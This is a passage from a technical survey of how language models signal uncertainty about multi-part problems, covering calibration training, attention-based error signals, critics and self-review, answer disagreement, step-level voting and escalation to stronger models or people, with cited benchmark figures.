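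A language model that judges the reliability of each part correctly could still be overconfident about the whole solution if it doesn't allow for the number of parts. In the toy model, where a language model gets each part right 90% of the time, its chance of a right answer is 59% with five parts and 1.5% with forty. If it judges the whole solution by how reliable a typical part looks, it will state 90% in both cases, which is 31 points too high for five parts and over 88 points too high for forty.

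Nobody has shown that language models make this particular mistake. The closest evidence is a comparison, cited by Barkan and colleagues, in which Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models' calibration was less sensitive to task difficulty than people's. But the questions were multiple-choice, and tasks can be difficult for many reasons besides having interacting parts.

Researchers could test this with Boolean satisfiability by adding clauses to a formula and comparing each model's stated confidence with its accuracy at every step. If the two fell together, the model could be responding to the added difficulty or just to the longer prompt. To rule out the second explanation, some of the formulas should contain many clauses that repeat one another, which makes the prompt longer but the problem no harder.

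### Signals inside the model

A model's internal states may hold information about errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, and researchers with access to those states can look for it. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on internal states that could partly detect errors the model repeated in every sample. This is the best evidence so far that such a signal adds something to disagreement among answers.

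More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, looked at a different internal quantity. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, several components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each token affects the next step. If head $h$ in layer $l$ gives token $i$ the weight $\alpha_{l,h,i}$, the average entropy of the $H$ heads in that layer is

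$$E_l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(-\sum_i \alpha_{l,h,i}\ln \alpha_{l,h,i}\Big)$$

A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of zero, and one that spreads it evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of about 4.6. More and Pawar then measure how much this figure varies across the $L$ layers, where $\bar{E}$ is the average over layers:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(E_l-\bar{E})^2}$$

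They hypothesise that attention shifts more erratically between layers when reasoning breaks down. They trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from several attention measures, including how erratically attention shifts, and compared it with a classifier that used output probabilities, testing both on two small Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, the attention classifier had an AUROC of 0.699, only slightly above the other classifier's 0.690. On the harder MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.675 against 0.626 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.658 against 0.582 for the one with 3 billion.

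These gains are real but small, and they may not come from the variation between layers. The average and maximum entropy of attention had large weights in the classifier, so these simpler measures may account for much of the improvement. More and Pawar didn't compare their method with sampling. Althoubi's agreement scores on MATH-500 were above 0.9, but the comparison is rough because those scores came from newer Qwen models and eight samples per question. Attention measures need only one run, but users of closed models such as GPT and Claude can't get them.

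The length of the reasoning is easier to observe. But the longer runs in Hägele and colleagues' study varied more without being much less accurate, so length may predict disagreement among samples better than it predicts whether a particular answer is wrong. Models can also reason at length about unanswerable questions, which makes length harder to interpret, because a long run could come from a missing fact, a difficult calculation or a model repeating itself.

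### Training models to state their uncertainty

Part of the overconfidence may come from how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and a program adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Declining to answer also scores 0, so the model learns to guess, since even a wild guess might be right.

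Damani and colleagues (2025) changed the score so that the model also has to state a confidence. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The average score is highest, at $p^2$, when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its true chance $p$ of being right. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 30% chance of being right, a model that claims certainty scores −0.40 on average, while one that states 30% scores 0.09.

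Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended this to several answers. Their model reasons once, then lists $K$ different candidates, each with its own confidence. Its reward is the number of right candidates minus the average squared gap:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

Suppose a model answers the school's question about weekly hours with 14 at 50%, 15 at 30% and 16 at 10%. The model scores 0.88 if 14 is right and −0.12 if none of the three is right.

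The team trained Qwen3-8B to give three candidates on three kinds of task: medical diagnosis from a short description, questions from HotpotQA with some of the necessary paragraphs removed, and short Python programs from MBPP. For comparison, they trained models to give one answer and sampled each of them three times. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between accuracy and confidence for the answer each model ranked first, or for its only answer:

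| Reward | Diagnosis | Missing paragraphs | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 34 | 48 | 56 |
| One answer, correctness and confidence | 2 | 13 | 53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Three answers, correctness and confidence | 1 | 31 | 37 |

Rewarding confidence worked very well on diagnosis. However, a diagnosis counted as right if it was on a list of plausible conditions, so a confidence of 40% means a 40% chance that the diagnosis is on the list, not that the patient has the condition. On programs, the closest of the three tasks to problems with interacting parts, even the best model's confidence was off by 37 points.

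When confidence was rewarded, asking for several candidates lowered the first answer's accuracy from 55% to 43% on diagnosis but raised it from 27% to 48% on programs. On the questions with missing paragraphs, the first candidate was right 19% of the time, and at least one of the three was right 27% of the time. Listing three candidates in one response took at most about half the tokens needed to sample three separate answers.

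Ordinary training also affects how much a model's answers vary. Puri and colleagues collected 30 diagnoses per case from models trained only on correctness. On average, the single-answer model produced about four different diagnoses per case and the multi-answer model about eight. Training that rewards only one right answer can thus make a model's answers agree more, even when several answers deserve consideration, so a user who relies on disagreement as a warning would get fewer warnings.

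Candidates within one response cannot replace independent samples. The model writes the second candidate with the first in its context, and training rewards it for making them different. Three candidates will therefore differ whether the model's uncertainty is very low or very high, and only the stated confidences can distinguish the two cases.

On the questions with missing paragraphs, the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the candidates less than 30% of the time. The model should have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed. This matters for large problems. In the toy model with forty parts, the three most likely answers together appear in less than 2% of runs, so well-calibrated confidences in those three would leave more than 98% for other answers.

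## Do critics recognise when a problem needs more analysis?

Models often overestimate their own answers, so a user may pass the answers to a critic. The best critics of 2026 are good at picking the better of two answers. There is much less evidence that critics can detect when none of the answers is reliable and the problem needs more analysis.

### Three jobs for a critic

A school that has several timetables from a model could ask a critic to find a mistake in one, choose the best one, or say whether any is safe to use yet. A critic can be good at the first two tasks and still not see that none of the timetables is safe to use.

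In the toy model with forty parts, a set of twenty runs contains no right answer about 74% of the time. Even a critic that always picks the best of the twenty answers would return a wrong one in those cases.

Skill at finding mistakes isn't enough either. Suppose a critic finds a mistake in 80% of wrong answers and reports a nonexistent one in 10% of right answers. On problems with five parts, an answer that passes this review is right 87% of the time. On problems with forty parts, it is right only 6% of the time, because almost every answer is wrong and the critic misses a fifth of the wrong ones. To judge how likely a passing answer is to be right, the critic would need to know roughly how often the model solves problems of this kind.

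The school would need the same knowledge after finding a mistake. With five parts, a fresh run has a 59% chance of being right, so it could try again. With forty parts, the chance is 1.5%, so it would need a different approach.

### Self-review without feedback

Much of the early work on critics had models review their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then answer again. Nobody told the models whether they had been right. On the word problems of GSM8K, all four models ended up less accurate than they began:

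| Model | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When the researchers used the known answers to stop the process as soon as a model was right, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% instead. The reviews therefore did harm by leading the models to give up right answers.

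Let $a$ be the accuracy before a review, $h$ the share of right answers that the review spoils, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The accuracy afterwards is $a(1-h) + (1-a)f$, so the review helps only if

$$\frac{f}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To improve on 95.5% accuracy by revising its answers, GPT-4 had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. When most answers are right, the harm from even rare false alarms can outweigh the gains from fixes. On a forty-part problem, almost no answers are right to begin with, so revision can spoil very few, but a successful fix has to correct about four mistakes at once.

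The wording of the request also mattered. With a different instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's final score was only half a percentage point below the score for its first answers, a difference of one question on the 200-question test.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) traced the weakness to finding mistakes, since models could correct a mistake once someone told them where it was. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes earlier work in which models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. All these results predate models that reason at length before answering, so they are poor evidence about the leading models of 2026.

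### Trained critics

Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, tested newer critics on questions about images, such as which of two objects is closer. Self-review still lowered the scores of their base model, a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model averaged 66.3% over six benchmarks, but only 60.4% when it revised its own answers and 61.2% when it chose among several of them.

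Critics with special training did little better. The team tested five that other researchers had trained on labelled examples, and average accuracy with them ranged from 58.0% to 66.2%. Each lowered accuracy on at least two benchmarks. One critic, LLaVA-Critic, raised accuracy on depth questions from 76.4% to 81.6% but lowered it on counting and position questions from 74.3% to 67.5%. These drops suggest that the critics steered the model away from good steps, though accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate a false-alarm rate.

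The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study are much stronger critics. But they had to pick one of two responses, so their high accuracy doesn't show whether they would have rejected both when neither was good enough.

### Disagreement at each step

VERDICT is a system that looks for unreliable work before the model reaches a final answer. The base model writes three candidates for its next reasoning step, and three judges score each candidate from 0 to 1. One judge checks the candidate against the image, another checks its logic, and the third checks that it stays on the question.

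The program next moves the judges' scores towards each other. If judge $i$ gave the score $\hat{s}_i$, and the other two have an average adjusted score of $\bar{s}_{-i}$, the judge's own adjusted score is

$$s_i = \frac{\bar{s}_{-i} + \lambda_i \hat{s}_i}{1 + \lambda_i}$$

where a higher $\lambda_i$ keeps the score closer to the judge's original one. The image judge has the highest value, 1.5, and the other two have 1.0 and 0.8. The program accepts a candidate if the adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and lie, on average, less than 0.1 from that mean.

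Suppose the judges give 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their mean is high enough, but their average distance from it, 0.11, is too large, so the program rejects the step. It would accept a step that all three judges scored 0.7, even though the average before adjustment is the same.

The researchers compared these decisions with the final answers on two benchmarks of spatial reasoning. The hit and false-alarm rates below follow from their figures and from the share of steps that the program accepted (78% and 85%):

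| Measure | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected steps that belonged to wrong chains | 51.9% | 27.1% |
| Accepted steps that belonged to wrong chains | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| Hit rate: steps in wrong chains that the program rejected | 28% | 22% |
| False-alarm rate: steps in right chains that it rejected | 18% | 13% |
| AUROC of the judges' disagreement | 0.65 | 0.66 |

A critic's rejection of a step is a weak sign that the final answer is wrong. On 3DSRBench, about 41% of all steps belonged to chains that ended wrongly, compared with 52% of rejected steps. On CV-Bench-3D, nearly three-quarters of the rejected steps belonged to chains that ended correctly.

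The figures also measure the judges' skill only indirectly. A wrong chain may contain many sound steps, which makes the judges look worse than they are. The program discards a rejected step whenever it has an accepted one to use instead, so the discarded step can't have caused the wrong answer. Disagreement may partly reflect hard questions rather than bad steps. The three judges are copies of the same model with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes.

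VERDICT still raised the base model's average accuracy from 66.3% to 70.2%, compared with 68.7% when the program chose the candidate with the highest average score. But on 3DSRBench, disagreement was more useful for ranking candidate steps than for rejecting them. Accuracy there rose from 59.0% to 60.3% when the program ranked the candidates without applying the rejection rule.

At about 15% of steps, the program rejected all three candidates, which is close to a judgement that the problem needs more analysis. The questions where this happened were harder. On 3DSRBench, VERDICT got 48% of them right, compared with 59% overall. The program carries on with the best of the rejected candidates, although it could instead stop and pass the question to a person.

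### Unstable rankings

VERDICT's judges score steps, but a warning might also come from how a model ranks whole solutions. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, wanted a signal that could work even when all the answers match. Their method has three stages:

- The model solves a question five times, each time under a different instruction, such as splitting the problem up or relating it to a simpler one.
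- The same model compares the solutions in pairs and picks the better one. Each trial uses four random pairs that together connect all five solutions, and there are five trials.
- For each trial, a program turns the model's choices into a ranking, in which every solution has a share and the shares add up to one.

To get the shares, the program first estimates a strength $\theta_i$ for each solution, assuming that solution $i$ beats solution $j$ with probability

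$$\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

It then applies PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, to these probabilities. If $\pi^{(m)}$ is the set of shares from trial $m$, $\bar{\pi}$ is their average over $M$ trials, and $H$ is entropy, the instability of the ranking is

$$H(\bar{\pi}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(\pi^{(m)})$$

This is zero if every trial gives the same shares. If five trials each gave all the weight to a different solution, it would be $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

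In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out a sum with many nested minus signs. One part came to 100,000 inside six more minus signs. Those signs cancel in pairs, so adding 1 gives the correct answer, 100,001. All five solutions gave −99,999, so a count of the answers would show no disagreement. Most had miscounted the signs, and one had misread the grouping.

The model's comparisons were less steady. It preferred the first solution to the second in two trials and the second to the first in two others, citing clarity for both preferences. Another solution's share varied between 5.5% and 21%. The paper reports an instability of 0.035, about thirty times the 0.001 for a similar sum that all five solutions got right. But the paper's printed shares for the two sums give about 0.024 and 0.002, so the ratio may be closer to fifteen.

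The method needs solutions that differ in their reasoning. In another example, Claude had to name the university where a singing group began, but the answer wasn't in the documents it received. Claude reported this in much the same way in all five solutions. They counted as wrong because the official answer was Indiana University, although declining was arguably the right response. The ranking was as stable as for a correct answer. Similarly, if the model misread one rule for the same reason in all ten timetables, its ranking of them might be stable and give no warning.

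Chaudhury and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks. They counted a question as unreliable if any of its five solutions was wrong. These are the AUROC scores for detecting unreliable questions among 993 arithmetic problems:

| Model | Ranking instability | Disagreement among answers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.936 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.837 | 0.899 | 0.924 |
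| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.668 | 0.958 | 0.956 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0.841 | 0.948 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.656 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

The definition of an unreliable question favours disagreement among answers, because it includes every question on which the answers disagree. Disagreement misses only the questions on which the answers are unanimous but wrong. If these make up a share $U$ of the unreliable questions, the AUROC of disagreement is $1 - U/2$. That implies a share of about 20% for DeepSeek R1 but only 2% for Claude, so the rankings could add little for Claude.

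The one large gain, for Nova Premier, is doubtful because another table in the same paper lists 0.986 instead of 0.948 for disagreement among the model's answers, which would remove most of the gain. On HotpotQA's document questions, adding the rankings made Claude's results worse.

The model's preferences contain some information. Replacing them with random choices on the arithmetic problems lowered the average AUROC of ranking instability from 0.81 to 0.57. But DeepSeek R1 still scored 0.75 with random choices, so part of its score must come from something other than its preferences.

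Users most need to know how often unstable rankings distinguish unanimous wrong answers from unanimous right ones. The paper gives examples but no rate, so the sum with the minus signs shows only that the method can expose a wrong consensus.

### Judging real work

Open-ended work has no answer key, so a model must judge for itself when a draft is good enough. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch holds the models to the same standards as its human staff. The October round it describes covered 11 tasks and six models, and the leading models scored 65% on average, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

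A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

Research tasks have interacting parts, since the choice of question affects which data to collect and what the results can show. A model that stops at its first attempt may not have recognised that the task needs more analysis, and if it also overrates its own draft, it is less likely to continue. But it may also stop because its training rewarded finishing quickly. The finding comes from one organisation's judgement of a small number of tasks, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

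### A direct test

Researchers could test critics on this question by running a model 20 times on each of several hundred problems with known answers. They might call a problem settled if at least 18 runs agree, and scattered if no answer appears more than four times. A critic would then see each problem with only one of the model's answers, and estimate the chance that another run would give the same answer. The AUROC of these estimates would measure how well the critic distinguishes settled problems from scattered ones.

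Most answers to scattered problems are wrong and most answers to settled ones are probably right, so a critic could score well just by finding mistakes. The researchers should therefore compare wrong answers only with other wrong answers, and right answers only with other right ones. They should also show some critics the problem without any answer. If those critics do equally well, seeing the answer doesn't help, and the critics are only recognising problems that look hard.

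None of the studies above ran this test, and it isn't clear whether anyone has. The closest test is a baseline in Chaudhury and colleagues' paper. A verifier saw one solution at a time and gave a verdict and a confidence, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers averaged its confidence over the five solutions to each question and used the average to predict which questions were unreliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the AUROC was 0.92 on the arithmetic problems. On AIME 2024 it was 0.14, so the verifier was usually more confident about the unreliable questions than about the reliable ones.

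A score so far below 0.5 may be partly an artefact. The request was unclear about whether a verifier that rejected a solution should state its confidence in the solution or in the rejection. The researchers used only the number, so a firm rejection could have counted as high confidence in the solution.

The results on AMC come closest to the direct test. Disagreement among answers had an AUROC of 1.00 for all five models, so the unreliable questions were exactly those on which the five answers differed. The verifier's confidence had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.60, no better than chance overall. But this version of AMC has only 40 problems, and a leading model with time to reason might do much better.

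A critic that passed the direct test could replace twenty runs with one review. It would still not protect against a wrong answer that the runs agree on, because it would correctly report that the model's answer is settled. Researchers should therefore also measure how often critics flag settled wrong answers.

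## What further analysis helps when samples disagree?

Counting the answers or using a critic may indicate that a model's answer is unreliable, but the user still has to decide what to do about it. A school that gets ten different timetables from a model could draw more samples, have the model compare the ten, turn the rules into a program, split the problem up, try a stronger model or ask a person. Each of these corrects a different kind of mistake.

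### Drawing more samples

More samples help when the right answer is the model's most likely one but the sample is too small to show it, as with twenty runs in the forty-part toy model. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more samples only make it more likely to come out as the most common answer.

Adaptive sampling saves computation by stopping once the lead looks safe. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains a common rule that uses only $v_1$ and $v_2$, the counts of the two most frequent answers. Let $\theta$ be the leader's true share of the votes for those two answers. If every value of $\theta$ was equally likely at the start, then after the votes

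$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1+1,\; v_2+1)$$

and the program stops when the probability that $\theta$ exceeds one half passes a threshold, such as 95%. That probability is 99.4% for nine votes to one, 62% for five to four, and 50% when all ten answers differ. Four matching answers at the start give 97%, so the program would stop there. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another rule, which stops as soon as a run of recent answers all match.

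Both rules predict whether the leading answer will win the vote, not whether it is correct, so sampling may stop early on a wrong answer that most runs share.

Waiting for every sample to agree doesn't work well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often advisers split on a yes-or-no question. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases and all 20 agree in only 12%. Samples from one model share biases, so they would probably split less often than independent advisers and be wrong together more often.

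### Finding where the solutions part

A vote uses only the final answers, but the working may show why they differ. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning*, have a model study the disagreements in four steps:

1. The model solves the problem 25 times in separate runs.
2. Several reviewers, which are new calls to a model, read the proposed solutions. Their instructions are to check the shared steps briefly and to concentrate on the points where the solutions part, because these are probably the hardest.
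3. Each reviewer writes a new solution. It may adopt an answer that only a few runs gave, or work out a new one if every proposal looks wrong.
4. If all the reviewers reach the same answer, the program returns it. Otherwise, their solutions become the proposals for the next round.

The researchers tested a version with a single round of 25 reviewers, and a repeated version with eight reviewers per round and up to ten rounds. If the reviewers still disagree at the end, the repeated version returns the majority answer along with the minority's. These are the results for the open model GPT-OSS-120B:

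| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 74.3% | 74.1% | 1 |
| One round of review | 88.1% | 87.2% | 50 |
| Repeated rounds | 93.3% | 92.0% | 36 |

The repeated version used fewer calls because most problems needed only one round, which takes 33 calls. The extra calls went to problems where reviewers still disagreed.

Review also did better than voting. A majority of the original samples were right on 23 of the 30 problems from 2024, and a majority of the reviewers were right on 27. With so few problems, the five-point gap between one round and repeated rounds is about one and a half problems. One round helped the same model less on other benchmarks, raising its accuracy from 83.9% to 84.6% on MATH-500 and from 79.3% to 81.4% on MMLU-Pro.

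One of the AIME problems shows how review can fix a mistake about interacting parts. It asks how many ways there are to place white and black chips on a five-by-five grid so that each row and each column has chips of only one colour and no further chip fits. The answer is 902, but an easy mistake is to colour the five rows and five columns independently, which gives $2^{10}$, or 1,024 ways. This overcounts because the row colours limit the column colours. If every row is white, for example, a black column would be empty, and a white chip would still fit there. So either everything is one colour, or both colours appear among the rows and among the columns, which gives $1 + 1 + 30 \times 30 = 902$.

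In a run with four reviewers, the first-round answers were 1,024, 13,806, 1,024 and 122. Two reviewers found the missing condition in the second round and gave the right answer, 902, and all four did so in the third. The right answer was probably in the pool from the start, because one first-round reviewer listed 902 among the other proposed counts and dismissed it, though Wen and colleagues describe the run as a recovery from a pool that contained only wrong answers.

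Agreement among reviewers who read the same proposals is weaker evidence than agreement among eight separate runs, because the reviewers are not independent samples. They can also pick up mistakes from the proposals. When the pool included proposals from three weaker models, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy after one round on AIME 2024 was 84.0% instead of 88.1%. But the accuracy of Llama 3.3, a weaker model, rose from 23.2% to 62.4% when it could read the mixed pool.

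### When the answers are too scattered

Wen and colleagues also measured how the benefit of review depends on dispersion, using the spread of the answers' embeddings. They found three ranges:

- Near zero, there is little to gain because the solutions hardly disagree.
- Up to about 0.3, review helps most, and the gain grows with dispersion.
- Beyond about 0.3, the gain levels off or shrinks. They suggest passing these problems to a person or a stronger model.

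The toy model suggests why review might stop working. In 25 runs on a problem with five parts, four or five of the parts are each wrong in at least one run. With forty parts, about 37 are. A reviewer would have to settle all 37 disagreements correctly and recognize that they are separate.

The cut-off of 0.3 comes from a few models and benchmarks, so it may not hold elsewhere. Each point on the researchers' charts covers all problems at or above a given dispersion, so a few problems with very scattered answers can determine the results at the high end. The cut-off also depends on the embedding model. If 25 answers all differ but their embeddings have an average similarity of 0.75, the dispersion is only 0.24, which falls in the range where review should help most. A school would therefore have to find its own cut-off using problems with known answers.

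Measuring dispersion this way also takes 25 samples before any review begins. Wen and colleagues suggest that future systems could start with about five.

### Corrections and new errors

Further analysis can replace a right answer with a wrong one, and a change in overall accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, therefore count the two effects separately. Suppose a method overrides the plurality answer in $O$ of $N$ cases. In $R$ of these it corrects an error, and in $D$ it spoils a right answer. The remaining overrides replace one wrong answer with another and make no difference. The change in accuracy is

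$$\Delta A = \frac{R-D}{N} = \frac{O}{N}\left(\frac{R}{O}-\frac{D}{O}\right)$$

If a method overrides the majority answer on 40 of 1,000 problems, correcting 25 errors and changing five right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises by two percentage points. Another method could achieve the same rise by correcting 20 errors and introducing none, which would be better for a user who has already acted on the original answers.

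Ma and Zhang tested three open models, R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, on 150 questions from recent mathematics contests. They took the plurality answer of 16 samples, then collected eight more answers from another source. They overrode the vote only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer, and also tried stricter rules that required six, seven or eight. With the five-vote rule, the results were:

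| Source of the eight extra answers | Votes overridden | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 1.0% | +0.7 points |
| Programs by the same model | 5.0% | +2.1 points |
| A more accurate model | 11.3% | +8.6 points |
| A less accurate model | 4.7% | −1.2 points |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. When the vote was wrong, the eight extra answers usually were split (60% of cases) or supported the same wrong answer (31%).

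Ma and Zhang tested something different from Wen and colleagues, so the two results need not conflict. Ma and Zhang's extra answers were fresh samples from a model that had not seen the first 16, so they show the value of more samples. Wen and colleagues' reviewers read the earlier solutions. Ma and Zhang came closer to this kind of review in a side experiment on GPQA, where R1-8B saw the candidate answers before solving the question again. The new solutions unanimously favoured a different answer 13 times, and each time the change corrected an error, though some of these cases may involve the same question.

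They also found that when the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases. Even a perfect method for choosing among those samples would have left the other 57% of errors in place.

Choosing better among the answers can still recover some of the 43%. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank a model's answers by five features, including how often an answer appears and whether the solutions that reach it share similar intermediate steps. With 99 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking improved accuracy over a plain vote by a relative 4% to 8% on three benchmarks. The program needs training questions with known answers, which a school may not have.

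### Running programs

A program can help with problems that have many interacting parts because it can search many combinations and test each one against all the rules. In Ma and Zhang's test, programs corrected 2.8 errors and introduced 0.7 per 100 votes when five of the eight had to agree. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.6 and introduced none. Requiring more than six to agree mainly reduced the number of corrections, because many programs failed to run or gave no usable answer.

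Running the programs seems to help more than only having the model write them. When Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-20b predict the outputs of the same programs instead of running them, the predictions led to no overrides. Real outputs led to 15 overrides and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, though all 15 overrides came from five questions.

A program also gives the user a second way to reach an answer. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* treats a match between a written solution and a program's output as a strong reason to stop sampling. A written solution and a program are less likely to share an arithmetic error than two written solutions, although a misread rule can affect both.

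### Voting on each small step

When complete answers are too varied for a vote, a user can sometimes take votes on smaller pieces of the answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the resulting position. The program kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move.

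Suppose each call is right with probability $p$ and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

If each call is right 99% of the time, the chance of solving a million-move Tower of Hanoi without error is about 34% with a lead of three votes and 99% with a lead of four. Without voting, it is practically zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible.

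Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format. Such responses were wrong more often and tended to be wrong on the same steps, so a wrong answer could have won the vote. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the finished solution had no errors.

The saving disappears if each call handles many steps, because complete answers then rarely match. If each step is right 90% of the time, the whole task takes about 60 times as much compute with forty steps per call as with one, for the same voting lead. Voting on whole answers in the forty-part toy model has the same problem.

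The method requires that a problem split into steps a model can solve separately, and that on every step the right answer be more likely than any wrong one. The Tower of Hanoi meets the first requirement because the position of the disks and the strategy determine the next move. A timetable usually doesn't, since the right hour for chemistry depends on the other classes. If a model is given only the chemistry class, it might answer ten o'clock in all ten samples and leave no valid hour for a class added later. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can't be split this way.

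Checker Jumping can fail the second requirement. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that most moves were easy for the models, but on a few moves some models were wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right move in 23% of cases, and requiring a ten-vote lead does so in only 2%. Later calls can't undo a wrong move because each is given only the current position.

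One remedy is to look further ahead when samples disagree. The program first samples several next moves and accepts the move if they all match. Otherwise, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the program picks the next move by a vote among these longer solutions. Planning ahead can expose a bad move, because such a move soon leads to a contradiction. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour, while single-move calls failed beyond 11. But a wrong move still gets through if all the first samples agree on it.

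Looking ahead restores some of the context lost when a problem is split into parts, so it suits problems whose dependencies reach only a few steps. It may not be enough for a timetable, where the first class placed may conflict with the last.

### A stronger model or a person

When a stronger model is available, using it alone is often best. In Ma and Zhang's test, a vote among 16 answers from R1-8B was right on 69.6% of the questions. Letting Qwen3-30B override that vote, using eight answers of its own, raised accuracy to 83.6%. But a vote among those eight answers alone was right on 84.0%, so the weaker model's answers took extra computation without improving accuracy. No combination of two models was clearly better than the stronger one alone.

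The case for starting with a weaker model is that it saves money when most questions are easy. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the accuracy of a system that passes a share $\beta$ of its questions to a stronger model. If the weaker model is right on a share $a_L$ of all questions but wrong on a share $w$ of those it passes on, and the stronger model is right on a share $a_H$ of the latter, then

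$$\text{Accuracy} = a_L + \beta\,\big(a_H - (1-w)\big)$$

Suppose the weaker model passes 20% of questions to a stronger model and would have got 40% of those right. If the stronger model gets 55% of them right, overall accuracy rises by three points. If it also gets only 40% right, accuracy doesn't change, however good the stronger model is on other questions. This is a real risk when answers are highly scattered, because a problem that is hard for one model is often hard for another.

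Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested such systems on five benchmarks with a pool of eight models. Two-model systems were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than a single model. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. Disagreement between models can also trigger the extra calls. Liu accepted an answer when two models from the jury agreed and otherwise consulted all four, which was as accurate as always consulting all four.

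Unlike any of these methods, a person can say what an unclear rule was meant to require. If half the timetables give practical classes at least two hours and the other half give them at most two, a teacher can resolve this in a few seconds. The teacher should therefore see where the timetables differ and how many runs support each reading.

Reviewers can't check every answer, but if they check only the visibly doubtful ones, they miss errors that the model made confidently. In tests on financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing 20% of a model's answers for human review. Methods that relied on the model's outputs caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, while choosing answers at random would catch about 20%. Classifiers that used the model's internal states caught 26% to 40%, but most users don't have access to those states.

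*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the choice of what to review should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether the reviewer could fix it, and how long the review would take. A school might check the exam timetable before the lunch rota, even if the rota is more likely to be wrong.

### Accept, analyse further or abstain

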